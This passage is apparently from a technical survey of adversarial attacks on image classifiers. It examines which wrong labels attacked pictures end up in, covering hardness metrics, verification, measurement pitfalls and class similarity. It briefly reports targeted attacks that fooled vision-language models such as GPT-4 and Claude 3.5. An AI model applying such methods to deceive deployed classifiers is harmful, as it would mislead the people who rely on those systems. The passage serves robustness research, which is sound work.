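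A success rate doesn't show how much the attacker had to change. Papernot's group wanted one number that covers both, and defined the hardness of a source-target pair. With $\tau$ for the success rate and $d(s,t,\tau)$ for the average share of pixels changed at that success rate, it is

$$H(s,t) = \int d(s,t,\tau)\,d\tau \;\approx\; \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}(\tau_{k+1}-\tau_k)\,\frac{d_{k+1}+d_k}{2}.$$

To compute $H(s,t)$, they ran the attack with $K = 9$ different limits, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels, and made 9,000 attempts at each. Each limit gives a success rate $\tau_k$ and an average change $d_k$, and $H(s,t)$ is the area under the line through these nine points. A larger area means the source-target pair is harder. Averaging $H(s,t)$ over the sources $s$ would give a score for the target class.

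Hardness can make a class that is hard to reach look easy, because the area covers only the success rates that the attack achieves. Suppose one pair succeeds for every picture with 4% of the pixels changed, so $H$ is about 0.04. Another pair succeeds for only a tenth of the pictures and needs 10% of the pixels. Its $H$ is about 0.01, so it looks easier although it is much harder. This probably had little effect in the LeNet experiment, since nearly all attempts succeeded well below the largest limit. With a lower limit on changed pixels or a more robust network, it could reverse the ranking, so $H$ should always appear next to the highest success rate reached.

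The same group also proposed a way to predict hardness without completing an attack. For a picture $x$ and a target $t$, they compute the share of pixels that have no positive score in the saliency map at the first step. A value near 1 means that few pixels are useful starting points. The group found this measure accurate enough to predict hardness in their setting, but it describes only the first step and depends on one particular attack.

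### Proving that a class is out of reach

If an attack fails, a better one may still succeed. Formal verification gets around this by proving, for one network and one picture, that no change within the budget produces a given label. The quantity of interest is the critical $\epsilon$, the largest budget at which the picture is still safe from the target $t$:

$$\epsilon^*(x,t) = \sup\{\epsilon : \text{no } x' \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } x \text{ has } f(x') = t\}.$$

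For any budget $\epsilon$, the share of class-$i$ pictures with $\epsilon^*(x,j)$ below $\epsilon$ is the targeted risk $\mathrm{Risk}^{i\to j}_\epsilon$, apart from ties. For a correctly classified digit, the smallest of its nine values of $\epsilon^*(x,j)$ is its distance to the nearest mistake.

Bosman, Münz and colleagues, in *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, call the search for $\epsilon^*(x,t)$ one-to-one verification, and the version that allows any wrong label one-to-any verification. They ran the one-to-one version on three MNIST networks, starting from 100 training and 100 test images of the digit 9. It works as follows:

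1. Drop the nines that the network already misclassifies. This left between 86 and 98 images in each set.
2. Choose a target digit and two budgets from a grid between 0.001 and 0.8, in steps of 0.002.
3. Ask the verifier, a program called oval-bab, whether any change within each budget can produce the target. It returns a proof of safety or an adversarial example, unless it runs out of time (an hour) or memory.
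4. Narrow the range accordingly and repeat until a safe budget and an unsafe one lie next to each other on the grid. Record the safe one.

The recorded value is a lower bound on the true $\epsilon^*$, usually less than 0.002 below it. In about 2% of cases, the computation reached its time or memory limit, which can leave a wider gap.

The distributions of critical values differed significantly for most pairs of targets. Nine targets make 36 pairs per network, so a test at the 5% level would flag only about two by chance. The same target could also be much harder to reach on one network than on another. For target 6, the critical values on one network spread widely and seemed to form three clusters, which the group could not yet explain. An average would hide such a pattern, in which some images of a 9 would be close to being classified as a 6 and others very far from it.

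These results cover only one source digit, or one row of the table, so they don't show whether any digit is a sink. That row took about 5,000 searches, each with several queries. All ten source digits would take about 50,000, even though these networks are tiny by current standards. Bosman and colleagues expect that face recognition networks may be too complex for verifiers that always reach an answer.

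Critical values above 0.5, at the upper end of their grid, also need careful interpretation. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn any digit into a uniform grey square, so a value above 0.5 means that reaching the target takes a larger change than erasing the digit.

*Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (2020) had already checked wrong labels one at a time, from most to least likely to be reached by an attack, to speed up verification. Someone who only wants to know whether a picture is safe can stop at the first label that an attack can reach, but measuring target classes requires checking every label, which loses most of the time savings. The verifier also affects the measurement. A complete verifier, such as MipVerify, provides a real adversarial example when it finds that a picture is unsafe. An incomplete one can fail to prove that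 a safe picture is safe, and counting those failures as successful attacks would make a class look easier to reach than it is.

### How these numbers mislead

Unequal class sizes distort any score that pools pictures. In one dataset used by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, the classes are the ten AI image generators that made the pictures, and two of them supply 8,611 of the 17,411 pictures. For a target among the other eight, those two make up about 53% of the pool behind $\mathrm{ASR}_j$, whereas equal weights would give them 22%. A class close to one of those two would therefore look like a general sink. The definition of $\mathrm{Risk}^j_\epsilon$ avoids this by averaging over classes, and CFPS can too if it is computed from the shares $q_{ij}$ instead of the counts. The choice hardly matters for the MNIST table because the classes are of similar size. Weighting by counts gives digits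 8, 5 and 2 shares of 30.0%, 24.0% and 18.8% there.

Errors that were there before the attack should be subtracted as counts, not as percentages. Suppose a classifier gets 100 untouched pictures wrong and labels 40 of them "cat", then gets 1,000 wrong under attack and labels 300 of them "cat". The attack added 900 errors, of which 260, or 29%, were false cats. With ten equal classes, that is nearly three times an even share. Subtracting percentages would wrongly suggest that the attack steered pictures away from "cat", because CFPS falls from 40% to 30%.

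Published rates don't always correct consistently for errors made before the attack. Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, study programs that compare two satellite pictures of the same place and mark what has changed. Their rate for hidden changes counts only changes that the program had found before the attack. Their rate for false changes counts every unchanged pixel marked as changed, including any that the program had marked wrongly before the attack, although they describe it as measuring errors that the attack introduces. Because only the first rate is corrected for earlier errors, comparing the two would overstate how easily the label "changed" is reached.

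CFPS also doesn't show how many errors there are. If a defence cuts the errors on a test set from 3,000 to 1,500 and the false cats among them from 900 to 600, CFPS rises from 30% to 40%. By that measure "cat" has become a stronger sink, even though a third fewer pictures are misclassified as cats. A paper that reports only one of these results will mislead some readers.

Small samples are a bigger problem for columns and cells than for overall accuracy. If 10 out of 100 attacked pictures of one class reach a target, the 95% margin on that 10% is about 6 percentage points either way. In the study of emotions in video, anger and disgust count as nearly symmetric because their asymmetry is 0.022, which is a difference of one clip out of the 45 in each class. Even when a cell is empty because none of 100 pictures reaches the target, the true rate could be about 3%.

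The problem is severe on ImageNet. The usual validation set has 50 pictures per class, and 1,000 classes form 999,000 ordered pairs, about 20 for every picture, so most cells will be empty whatever the classifier does. Small samples also make errors look more concentrated than they are. With $n$ independent errors, the expected value of $\sum_j \mathrm{CFPS}_j^2$ is too high by $(1-\sum_j p_j^2)/n$, where $p_j$ are the true shares. If 1,000 errors fall uniformly at random on 1,000 labels, the effective number of targets is about 500 instead of 1,000. The fullest column is also fullest partly by chance, so its score tends to shrink when someone measures it again on new pictures.

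Testing only a few targets also can't show which class is easiest to reach. The five CIFAR-100 targets that *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* lists have an average success rate of 71%, but any of the other 95 classes could be easier to reach.

The class that is easiest to reach can also depend on the perturbation budget. Wei and colleagues show an image of a 1 that is misclassified as a 7 when the attack uses a step of 0.1 and as an 8 when the same attack uses a step of 0.2. The distribution of wrong labels across many images can shift too. *Almost for Free* (2026) attacks an ImageNet network with a small image filter and lists the most common wrong labels at two strengths. With the larger change, "swing" leads with 20.1% of the successful attacks, followed by "mountain bike" with 10.4%. With the smaller change, "window screen" has 39.1%, and no other label exceeds 1.6%. The leading label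 at each strength is rare at the other, so the choice of strength determines which class appears to be the sink.

Testing a range of budgets also lets you check the attack without further experiments. Every picture within a small budget is also within a larger one, so the targeted risk can't fall as $\epsilon$ grows. If the measured success rate falls, the attack is failing to find examples that exist. Wei and colleagues point out that single-step attacks are prone to this, since a large step can jump over the target region. The rule doesn't apply to CFPS or to $R_j$ from an untargeted attack, which can rise or fall with the budget because the classes compete.

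Finally, results from one network may not hold for another. In *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which adds artificial fog to aerial photographs, one network tends to label the results "golf course" and another "river", on the same dataset. Some patterns do hold across networks, and pictures of chaparral mostly become "forest" on all of them. The length of training can matter too. On MNIST, Wei and colleagues found that the easiest target was 8 after one pass through the training data, while the easiest targets were 2, 3 and 8 after ten passes, and 2, 4 and 5 after thirty.

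### A short procedure

1. Choose the norm and several budgets, from zero up to the largest change that leaves the true class recognisable to a person. Use equally many pictures per class, or weight the source classes equally.
2. Save the full table of counts at budget zero.
3. Run a strong untargeted attack at each budget and save the full tables. Compute $R_j$, CFPS and the effective number of targets, and subtract the errors from step 2 as counts. Keep the total number of errors next to every CFPS.
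4. Run a targeted attack from every class to every other class, leaving out pictures that already carry the target label. Average the success rates over the source classes, and make sure that they never fall as the budget grows.
5. For each class that stands out, remove its largest source and recompute. Compare its biggest cells with their mirror images.
6. Pick the suspected sinks on one half of the pictures and measure them on the other half, with error margins.
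7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 on several separately trained networks and with at least one other kind of attack. Where the networks are small enough, use one-to-one verification on the pairs that matter most.

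## How concentrated the errors are, and how far this depends on the attack

In one study of CIFAR-10, attacked images pile up under a single label, while in another, pairs of similar classes are mistaken for each other about equally often in each direction.

Medi and colleagues used PGD, with a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps, to attack adversarially trained versions of six networks, ranging from the fairly small ResNet-18 to DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision model. Averaged across the networks, "deer" had the fewest correct answers, but the wrong answers were most often "cat". They then ran a targeted version of the attack on one network, a ResNet-50, with a budget of only 2/255, and it succeeded more often when the target was "cat" than when it was "deer". They published these results mainly as coloured charts, so it is hard to say how many of the errors went to "cat".

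*Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, by Schwinn and colleagues, tests 19 robust models with Auto-PGD, a stronger variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Of the 10,000 test pictures, 3,298 kept their correct label on every model and 2,423 lost it on every model. These 2,423 were mostly birds, cats, deer and dogs. Some are hard for people too, such as a seaplane that the models classify as a ship.

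The group averaged the error tables of all the models and found only a few large cells, which mostly came in pairs. The models mistook cats for dogs and dogs for cats, and they confused cars and trucks in the same way. Other pairs, such as planes and ships or deer and frogs, seem to share a background more than a shape.

| | Medi and colleagues | Schwinn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 6 | 19 |
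| Untargeted attack | PGD, 20 steps | Auto-PGD |
| Averaged table | Includes correct answers | Errors only |
| Classes that lose the most pictures | Deer | Bird, cat, deer, dog |
| Where the errors go | Mostly "cat" | The other class of a similar pair |

### What a symmetric table allows

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a symmetric table can still have more errors in one column than in the others. If the classes are equally large and the table is exactly symmetric, every class gains as many pictures as it loses, so the class with the lowest accuracy has the most errors in its column. The "cat" column can therefore have the most errors in a symmetric table if attacks also cause cat pictures to be misclassified most often.

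Some measurements suggest that the same classes are the weakest under different attacks. Tian and colleagues tested four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models against five attacks. Cats had the lowest accuracy in all 20 combinations, and automobiles had the highest.

Their figures also show how strong a sink could be if the confusion table were symmetric. Under PGD, a model trained with the method of Mądry's group misclassified 74.7% of cats, 63.3% of deer and 28.4% of automobiles. The ten classes' error rates add up to 478.1%. With exact symmetry, "cat" would therefore receive 74.7/478.1, or 15.6%, of all errors, compared with 9.4% if each class's errors were spread evenly over the other nine. The effective number of target classes would be 9.1 out of 10, so the errors would be hardly concentrated at all.

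There is a general limit behind this. A class can't lose more pictures than it has, so in a symmetric table it can't gain more than that either. With $m$ equally large classes and an overall error rate $e$, this means

$$\mathrm{CFPS}_j \le \frac{1}{m\,e}.$$

With ten classes and half the pictures misclassified, a class can collect more than 20% of the errors only if the confusion table is asymmetric, meaning that some classes are mistaken for others more often than the reverse. On MNIST, the error rate was 90%, which lowers this limit to 11%, yet the digit 8 collected almost 30% of the errors. At least when an attack succeeds often, a strong sink therefore needs more errors going into it than out of it.

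The two CIFAR-10 studies disagree mainly about deer. In the table of Medi and colleagues, deer lose the most pictures but "cat" gains the most, which could not happen if the errors were exactly symmetric. Deer must lose more than they gain, or "cat" must gain more than it loses, or both. In a largely symmetric table, these imbalances should be small.

The choice of models could account for some of this. One model Tian and colleagues tested, trained with a defence called MART, correctly classified 35.4% of cats and 37.7% of deer under PGD. That gap is small enough that a different set of models could easily have the lowest accuracy on deer instead. An average over several models also doesn't show whether the "cat" column has a moderate number of errors on all of them or a very large number on one or two.

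Attacked pictures are mostly misclassified as similar classes. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) reports that, on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, 20-step PGD with the usual budget turned the six animal classes into one another much more easily than into vehicles. The pattern was clearer on this network than on an ordinarily trained one. Zhi and colleagues likewise found most of the confusion among cat, dog, bird, deer and frog.

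In the example from Tian and colleagues above, animals account for 72% of all errors. If nearly all of these errors mistake one animal for another, the six animal labels receive nearly three quarters of all errors, even if no single label stands out. "Cat" may then be a sink for other animals without attracting many trucks. To test this, one could leave out the vehicles and compare the "cat" column with an even spread over the animals alone.

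### How much of the "cat" column the attack adds

The networks mislabelled many pictures as "cat" even without an attack. On unaltered pictures, Medi and colleagues found high scores for "airplane" and "cat" but low scores for "bird", "deer" and "dog", even though the networks were least accurate on those last three classes. "Cat" still had the highest score when they tested pictures with common kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, that were not designed to fool a classifier.

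So the label attracts errors even without an attack, but an attack can make this much more harmful. The network of Mądry's group misclassified 1,270 unaltered test pictures (12.7%) and 5,420 (54.2%) under PGD. If "cat" received 20% of the errors both times, the number of pictures wrongly labelled "cat" would rise from 254 to 1,084. The CFPS would stay the same, even though the attacker had gained 830 more of these errors.

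If the score for "cat" rose instead, the attack would also be steering pictures toward "cat". The published charts don't show which of these happened. "Airplane" stood out on clean pictures, but the group mentions only the stripe at "cat" in the table for attacked pictures, which suggests that attacks do more than multiply existing errors.

The targeted test gives some independent support, because each label got its own attempts, so success with "cat" didn't take pictures away from "deer". But the test allowed changes of at most 2/255, which mostly succeed on pictures that already lie close to the boundary. The result therefore shows that more pictures start out near "cat" than near "deer", at least on that ResNet-50. It doesn't show which label an attacker could reach more often with larger changes.

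### Why an untargeted attack follows the runner-up

An attack is biased toward some wrong labels. With the cross-entropy loss, wrong classes with higher predicted probability have more influence on the attack. In the running example of the cat picture, "deer" has about twelve times as much influence as "truck".

This imbalance tends to grow during the attack. The ratio between the two pulls is $e^{z_{\text{deer}} - z_{\text{truck}}}$. If the first step raises the logit for "deer" by 0.3 and leaves "truck" unchanged, the ratio goes from 12 to 16, so the next step favours "deer" even more. A small early lead can decide the final label, although a picture may still end up in another class if that class's score rises faster.

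Some losses follow the runner-up more strictly. The one that Carlini and Wagner proposed is

$$L_{\mathrm{CW}} = \max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y,$$

which compares the true class only with the highest-scoring wrong class. "Truck" has no influence at all here until it overtakes "deer". Schwinn and colleagues used a close relative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which divides this difference by the gap between the highest and the third-highest logit. PGD normally uses cross-entropy. The two CIFAR-10 studies may therefore have pushed the same picture in somewhat different directions, and a loss that concentrates on the runner-up seems more likely to produce swaps between close pairs.

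The easiest class to reach is the one with the smallest logit gap relative to how fast the attack can close it, which is not always the runner-up. Suppose that the gap between "cat" and the runner-up, "deer", is 0.5 and shrinks by 10 for each unit of budget, while the gap between "cat" and "truck" is 3 and shrinks by 100. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the attack can reduce the gap to "truck" by 3.1, which is enough to close it, but can reduce the gap to "deer" by only 0.31. An attack aimed at "deer" would therefore fail, and the picture would wrongly be counted as safe.

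In this example, an untargeted attacker wouldn't seek out the most vulnerable category, although Zhi and colleagues write that one naturally will. The resulting table shows which labels the attack found, which may not be the closest ones.

Tian and colleagues changed only the attack's loss, multiplying the logits by a constant before applying softmax, which makes the probabilities more extreme. With a factor of 5, the pull of "deer" in the running example would be about 270,000 times that of "truck" instead of twelve times. On the MART model, this factor lowered accuracy under attack by 10.2 percentage points for deer and 9.1 for cats, but by only 0.9 for automobiles.

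On another of their models, a factor of 50 cut the accuracy on deer from 47.9% to 23.0%, but on horses only from 70.5% to 66.9%. Deer had been easier to classify correctly than birds under ordinary PGD, but now they were harder, even though the model and the budget were the same. These figures don't show which classes the misclassified pictures were assigned to, but the gradient formula suggests that most of the extra errors went to the runner-up.

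*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) changes the scale during training instead. Its gradient analysis agrees with the account above that the attack at first moves toward the prototypes of other classes (the directions the network associates with those labels) rather than simply away from the true class. In networks trained at high temperature, a picture tends to be about equally far from all the wrong prototypes, so the attack has no obvious nearest wrong class to move toward.

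The paper reports that these networks are also very robust to PGD. I would be inclined to doubt some of that robustness on the paper's own analysis, 

because the same training makes the probabilities of all the wrong classes very small. Small probabilities mean a small gradient, and an attack can stall on a small gradient even where an adversarial example exists.

### Adding noise to reach more labels

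Schwinn and colleagues thought that the narrow choice of targets was weakening attacks. Running a targeted attack against every wrong label usually finds more adversarial examples than one untargeted attack, but it takes nine runs per picture on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100. They designed a loss called Jitter to make a single untargeted attack try more labels.

Jitter first rescales the logits:

$$\hat z = \alpha\,\frac{z}{\|z\|_\infty},$$

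where $\|z\|_\infty$ is the largest logit in absolute value and $\alpha$ is a constant that the attacker chooses. This keeps the order of the classes but prevents very large or very small logits from stalling the attack. On four of the models they studied, all with unusual logits or confidence, ordinary PGD had overestimated accuracy by more than seven percentage points compared with stronger attacks.

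The loss then adds random noise to the model's output. If two wrong classes have nearly equal scores, the noise can put either of them ahead, so the attack doesn't always push towards the same one. A class that is far behind, like "truck" in the running example, would need much more noise to get ahead. A last component favours smaller changes, as long as they still succeed.

Jitter beat the earlier attacks on all 30 models tested, by up to 11.8 percentage points.

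More varied targets may have caused the improvement, but noise also helps an attack explore when the gradient is uninformative, and rescaling helps on models with awkwardly scaled logits. Comparing complete attacks can't separate these effects.

Two attacks can misclassify exactly the same pictures but send them to different classes, because a picture near several boundaries can be pushed across any of them. Success rate is therefore not the main issue when measuring sinks. An attack designed to vary its targets should tend to spread errors more evenly across classes. If one class collects many of the errors under both the standard loss and Jitter, the concentration is less likely to be a by-product of the attack pushing each picture toward its runner-up class.

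Such differences can be larger when there are more labels. On CIFAR-100, the errors of all the models together filled only 17% of the cells in the table, although an attack that spread its targets as widely as possible could have filled all of them. Some of the empty cells must represent changes that no attack could make within the budget, but others may represent labels that the attack never tried.

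### The same digits under two attacks

The comparison is cleaner on MNIST, because Wei and colleagues ran both untargeted FGSM and the targeted saliency-map attack on the same kind of network. The digits 8 and 2 were among the three easiest classes to reach under both attacks.

The overlap looks reassuring, but it largely disappears when each source digit is considered separately. The table gives the most common destination under FGSM with a step of 0.2 and the target with the highest success rate under the saliency-map attack:

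| True digit | FGSM: most common label | Saliency map: easiest target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 (69.1%) | 2 (97.0%) |
| 1 | 8 (52.4%) | 8 (97.0%) |
| 2 | 5 (34.1%) | 3 (28.5%) |
| 3 | 5 (27.2%) | 2 (48.3%) |
| 4 | 8 (57.1%) | 7 (76.8%) |
| 5 | 8 (34.1%) | 3 (59.2%) |
| 6 | 8 (30.7%) | 2 (81.5%) |
| 7 | 8 (38.5%) | 2 (63.6%) |
| 8 | 5 (38.0%) | 2 (85.8%) |
| 9 | 2 (33.6%) | 7 (94.4%) |

The two attacks' results agree only for the digit 1. The difference is clearest for zeros. FGSM turned 69.1% of them into fives, but the saliency-map attack did so for only 14.7%, even though five was the target class.

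The choice of attack has much less effect on which digits are easily pushed out of their class than on which digits they are pushed into. The five most vulnerable source digits are 1, 9, 6, 4 and 0, in that order, whether ranked by the share of pictures that FGSM dislodged or by the average success of the saliency-map attack over all nine targets. Across all ten digits, the rank correlation between the two attacks is 0.96 for source digits but only about 0.7 for target digits, where 1 would mean identical orders and about 0 unrelated ones.

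This result comes from one dataset and one kind of network, but it agrees with the CIFAR-10 results, where cats had the lowest accuracy under every attack that Tian and colleagues tried. The ranking of source classes seems to carry over fairly well from one attack to another. The ranking of target classes carries over less well, and a specific source-target pair may not carry over at all.

The predicted class also depends on the size of the step. The picture of a 1 that was classified as a 7 after an FGSM step of 0.1 was classified as an 8 after a step of 0.2. Both steps go in the same direction, so the larger one may cross the region classified as 7 and land in the region classified as 8.

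Wei and colleagues also tried a targeted version of FGSM on a picture of a 1, increasing the step from 0.1 to 0.4. The attack first got the picture classified as an 8 at 0.1, as a 7 at 0.15, and as a 2 and a 3 at 0.3. It never got the picture classified as a 0, 4, 5, 6 or 9.

A failed targeted attack doesn't show that a label is impossible to produce. A version of targeted FGSM with many small steps failed to turn any of the 1,135 ones in the test set into a zero, but the untargeted attack with a single step of 0.2 turned 6.8% of them, or about 77 images, into zeros. The comparison isn't fair, because the two attacks probably didn't change the images by the same total amount. Still, anyone who had run only the targeted attack would have wrongly concluded that no 1 could become a 0.

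Part of the ranking does stay the same when the network changes. The digit 2 was among the easiest targets for the saliency-map attack in the original network and when the group halved or doubled the number of features in its layers. The easiest targets were 2 and 3 in the smaller network and 2 and 8 in the larger one. The amount of training had a larger effect than the size of the layers.

### Newer attacks and newer models

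Recent work on differences between classes mostly measures which classes lose pictures. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2025), for example, tries to raise the accuracy of the worst class under attack. The columns of its confusion matrix are the true classes, so each column sum counts the pictures that a class loses, and a reader looking for sinks has to add up the rows instead. The paper also found that the weakest class on the training pictures may not be the weakest on the test pictures, which is a good reason to measure sinks on new pictures as well.

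*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* gives the most detailed recent figures for target classes on CIFAR-10. Its attack uses CLIP to make one fixed pattern for each target label and adds that pattern to every picture. The attack's average success rate across seven families of networks was 98% for "truck", 96% for "cat" and "car", 91% for "horse" and 90% for "dog".

"Cat" is an easy target here, but "truck" is easier, even though untargeted attacks on robust networks rarely turn an animal into a truck. The order also depends on the network. "Truck" was the easiest of the five targets on all five families of convolutional networks. Of the two families of transformers, a newer design, "car" was easiest on one and "cat" on the other.

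These results aren't directly comparable with the tables above, because the networks had not gone through adversarial training and the budget was 32/255, four times the usual one. With success rates so close to 100%, differences between targets would barely show. But the results suggest that how often untargeted attacks end in "cat" doesn't measure how easy that label is to reach in general. An attack that adds the same truck-like pattern to every picture doesn't depend on which class the network ranked second.

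The highest concentration in recent work comes from the image filter in *Almost for Free*, another attack that uses one recipe for all pictures. When the filter made the smaller of two changes, "window screen" received nearly 400 times as many errors as it would have if they were spread evenly across the classes. "Swing" became the most common wrong label with the larger change.

That switch may not be due to strength alone. The attack learns a separate filter for each strength, and the optimisation can end in different places on different runs, so the most common label might also differ between two filters trained at the same strength. Training several filters at each strength and comparing their most common labels would show whether it does.

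No one seems to have published a measurement of how the errors of vision-language models, which take a picture and answer in words, spread over a full set of labels under attack. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* reports success rates of up to 80% on GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, both since superseded, but these results come from 100 pictures and only one target, "hen", so they can't show whether "hen" is easier to reach than other labels.

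Free-form answers make that measurement harder, because "hen", "young chicken" and "a bird in a cage" could count as one label or as three. A researcher could avoid the problem by asking the model to choose from a fixed list, and then build the same table as for any other classifier. But the choice of list would affect the result, since the model's errors could only fall on labels in the list.

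## Similarity between classes as the cause

The usual explanation for where errors go is that a small change turns a picture into something similar, so an attacked cat becomes a dog and not a truck. Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. A small perturbation can only move a picture into a decision region that lies close to it.
2. Similar classes have regions that lie close together.
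3. Attacked pictures therefore end up mostly in classes similar to their own.
4. A class that is similar to many others collects errors from all of them and becomes an attack sink.

Most of the published evidence is about whether errors go to similar classes. This could happen without any class being a sink, because similar classes could be mistaken for each other in equal numbers.

### How far a small change reaches

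The claim that small changes reach only nearby class regions is true almost by definition, since "nearby" means within the allowed size of change. It helps explain why adversarial examples pile up in a few classes only if many class regions lie beyond that limit, and few seem to in ordinary networks.

Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, attacked three ordinary ImageNet networks. For each true class they picked the most similar and the least similar of the other labels and aimed five attacks at both. One of their measures of similarity came from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree, so that two breeds of dog share a recent branch and a dog and a teapot don't. On one network, EfficientNetV2-B0, the attacks reached the chosen label this often:

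| Attack | Most similar label | Least similar label |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27% | 2% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 30% | 4% |
| SPSA, which estimates the gradient from outputs | 22% | 2% |
| MIM, a many-step FGSM with momentum | 100% | 100% |
| PGD | 100% | 100% |

Similarity made a large difference with the weaker attacks but none with PGD, which also reached both similar and dissimilar labels at least 99% of the time on the other two networks. PGD could therefore get nearly any picture classified as nearly any label, so similarity didn't limit a capable attacker.

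Similarity between classes can still affect which label an attack reaches first. FGSM aimed at the least similar label changed the network's prediction for 88% of the pictures but produced the intended label for only 2%.

Similarity probably matters more on adversarially trained networks, where many labels do seem to be unreachable. Schwinn and colleagues' CIFAR-100 table, which has errors in only 17% of its cells, is some evidence for this.

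### Errors that stay among relatives

Some theory supports the idea that similar classes are easy to confuse. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that the distance between the means of two classes puts an upper limit on the robustness of any linear classifier that separates them, however it is trained. Deep networks aren't linear, so the idea also needs to be tested on them experimentally.

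Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DAFA*, adversarially trained two classifiers on five CIFAR-10 classes each, using the same cat pictures both times. Cats had the lowest accuracy under attack when the other four classes were animals, and the highest when they were not. The cats' weakness in the first classifier must therefore have come from the other classes.

Across all ten classes, the group found that a class's accuracy under attack fell as its average distance to the other classes fell. Accuracy showed no such relation to how much the pictures within a class varied. These results show how easily pictures leave a class, but not which classes they end up in.

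Tian and colleagues examined which classes attacked images were assigned to. On CIFAR-10, errors rarely crossed between animals and vehicles, as other groups also found. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, 6 and 8 were often confused with each other. The group then removed one CIFAR-10 class at a time and retrained the network. The attack had originally turned 200 cat pictures into dogs. With dogs removed from the training data, 119 of those pictures kept the label "cat" under attack. For these pictures, the presence of a similar class was a cause of the error, not just its destination. The attack still changed the labels of the other 81.

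In the largest study of destination classes, *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) started from 19,025 pictures that seven networks all labelled correctly. They attacked each picture on one network and tested the result on the others, which produced 289,244 adversarial examples that fooled a network other than the one attacked. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack and PGD with a budget of 38/255, nearly five times the usual one for CIFAR-10.

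These attacks were targeted. As the group explains in an earlier paper, *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021), each attack aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label, and if it failed, the group tried another, up to five times per picture. But they counted any wrong label from the second network, even if it wasn't the intended one. If the second network had usually given the intended label, its errors would look random.

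The wrong labels don't look random. In 71.1% of cases, the wrong label was among the second network's top five for the original image. The correct label takes one of those five places, so if errors were spread evenly over the 999 wrong labels, they would fall in the other four places 0.4% of the time.

The group also sorted the errors by WordNet category. The last column below gives the share that would stay within a category if the errors fell evenly on all 999 wrong labels:

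| Category of the source picture | Labels in category | Errors in the top five | Errors that stay in the category | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 130 | 75.7% | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Bird | 59 | 71.3% | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Wheeled vehicle | 43 | 80.0% | 58.6% | 4.2% |
| Feline | 13 | 75.9% | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Electronic equipment | 13 | 64.9% | 12.6% | 1.2% |
| Mechanism | 12 | 63.8% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

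The canine figure is less striking than the feline one, because ImageNet has so many dog breeds that an even spread would already keep 13% of the errors there. The feline figure is over 40 times what an even spread would give. Images of mechanisms were hardly ever misclassified as other mechanisms, even though most of their errors still went to labels that the network had ranked highly. WordNet groups mechanisms by what they do, and they may not look much alike.

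I would expect these numbers to overstate how strongly attacks in general favour similar classes, for two reasons.

 

The group checked the picture at every step of the attack and kept the version with the smallest change that fooled another network. This favours labels just across the nearest boundary. Many of the pictures also started close to a boundary. Ordinary noise or a change of contrast, within the same limit, changed the label of 9,615 of the 19,025 pictures on at least one network. A perturbation built for one network may act partly like such noise on another and move the picture into the runner-up class.

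The published figures also don't show whether any label is a sink, because they include the errors leaving each category but not those arriving from outside it. The 45,089 errors from one canine label to another average 347 per canine label, while the average ImageNet label received 289 errors in total, so canine labels received at least 20% more errors than average. But canine pictures also produced more errors, about 21 per source picture compared with 15 overall, so canine labels may just be a group of classes whose pictures are often mistaken for one another.

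### Similar in what sense

Two classes can be similar in their pixels, in the features a network has learned, or in people's judgement, and classes that are similar in one of these ways aren't always similar in the others.

Similarity in raw pixels is the least promising explanation. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) points out that the largest difference in any one pixel between two real pictures is nearly always close to 1, the full range. The usual attack budget on CIFAR-10 is about 0.03, so an attack almost never brings a cat picture close to a real dog picture. It only has to cross the classifier's decision boundary, which can be close to the cat picture even when every real dog picture is far away.

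The same paper found that, with Euclidean distance, versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with larger gaps between classes generally allowed more robust networks. This result is based on gaps averaged over all the classes, so it doesn't help predict which class attracts errors.

Networks often learn features that people would ignore. In *Semantic Depth Matters*, Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) compared the weights for each class in a network's last layer. Although people wouldn't call a reef and a fish similar objects, one network had similar weights for "coral reef" and "rock beauty", a reef fish, possibly because photographs tend to show them together.

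Tian and colleagues showed that such accidental similarity can redirect attacks. They trained a network on MNIST digits with coloured backgrounds, giving some digits the same colour. Under attack, the network tended to confuse digits that shared a background. It treated 2 and 3 as close because they shared one, although their shapes had not changed. The backgrounds affected its classification of unattacked digits much less.

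They also replaced the background of all 1,000 cat pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set with plain white and attacked the same network again:

| Label under attack | Original background | White background |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 262 | 403 |
| Dog | 254 | 136 |
| Airplane | 34 | 76 |

The number of cats labelled "dog" nearly halved, while the number labelled "airplane" more than doubled, presumably because many airplanes are photographed against a plain, bright sky. The animals in the pictures were the same, so "cats are similar to dogs" is at best shorthand for a claim about whole photographs.

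The explanation may be circular. If researchers call two classes similar because a network nearly confuses them, then "errors go to similar classes" means little more than "errors go to the labels that the network nearly chose". The top-five result of Ozbulak and colleagues has this problem because the ranking comes from the same network that makes the error. The distances that Lee and colleagues took from their trained network have the same problem.

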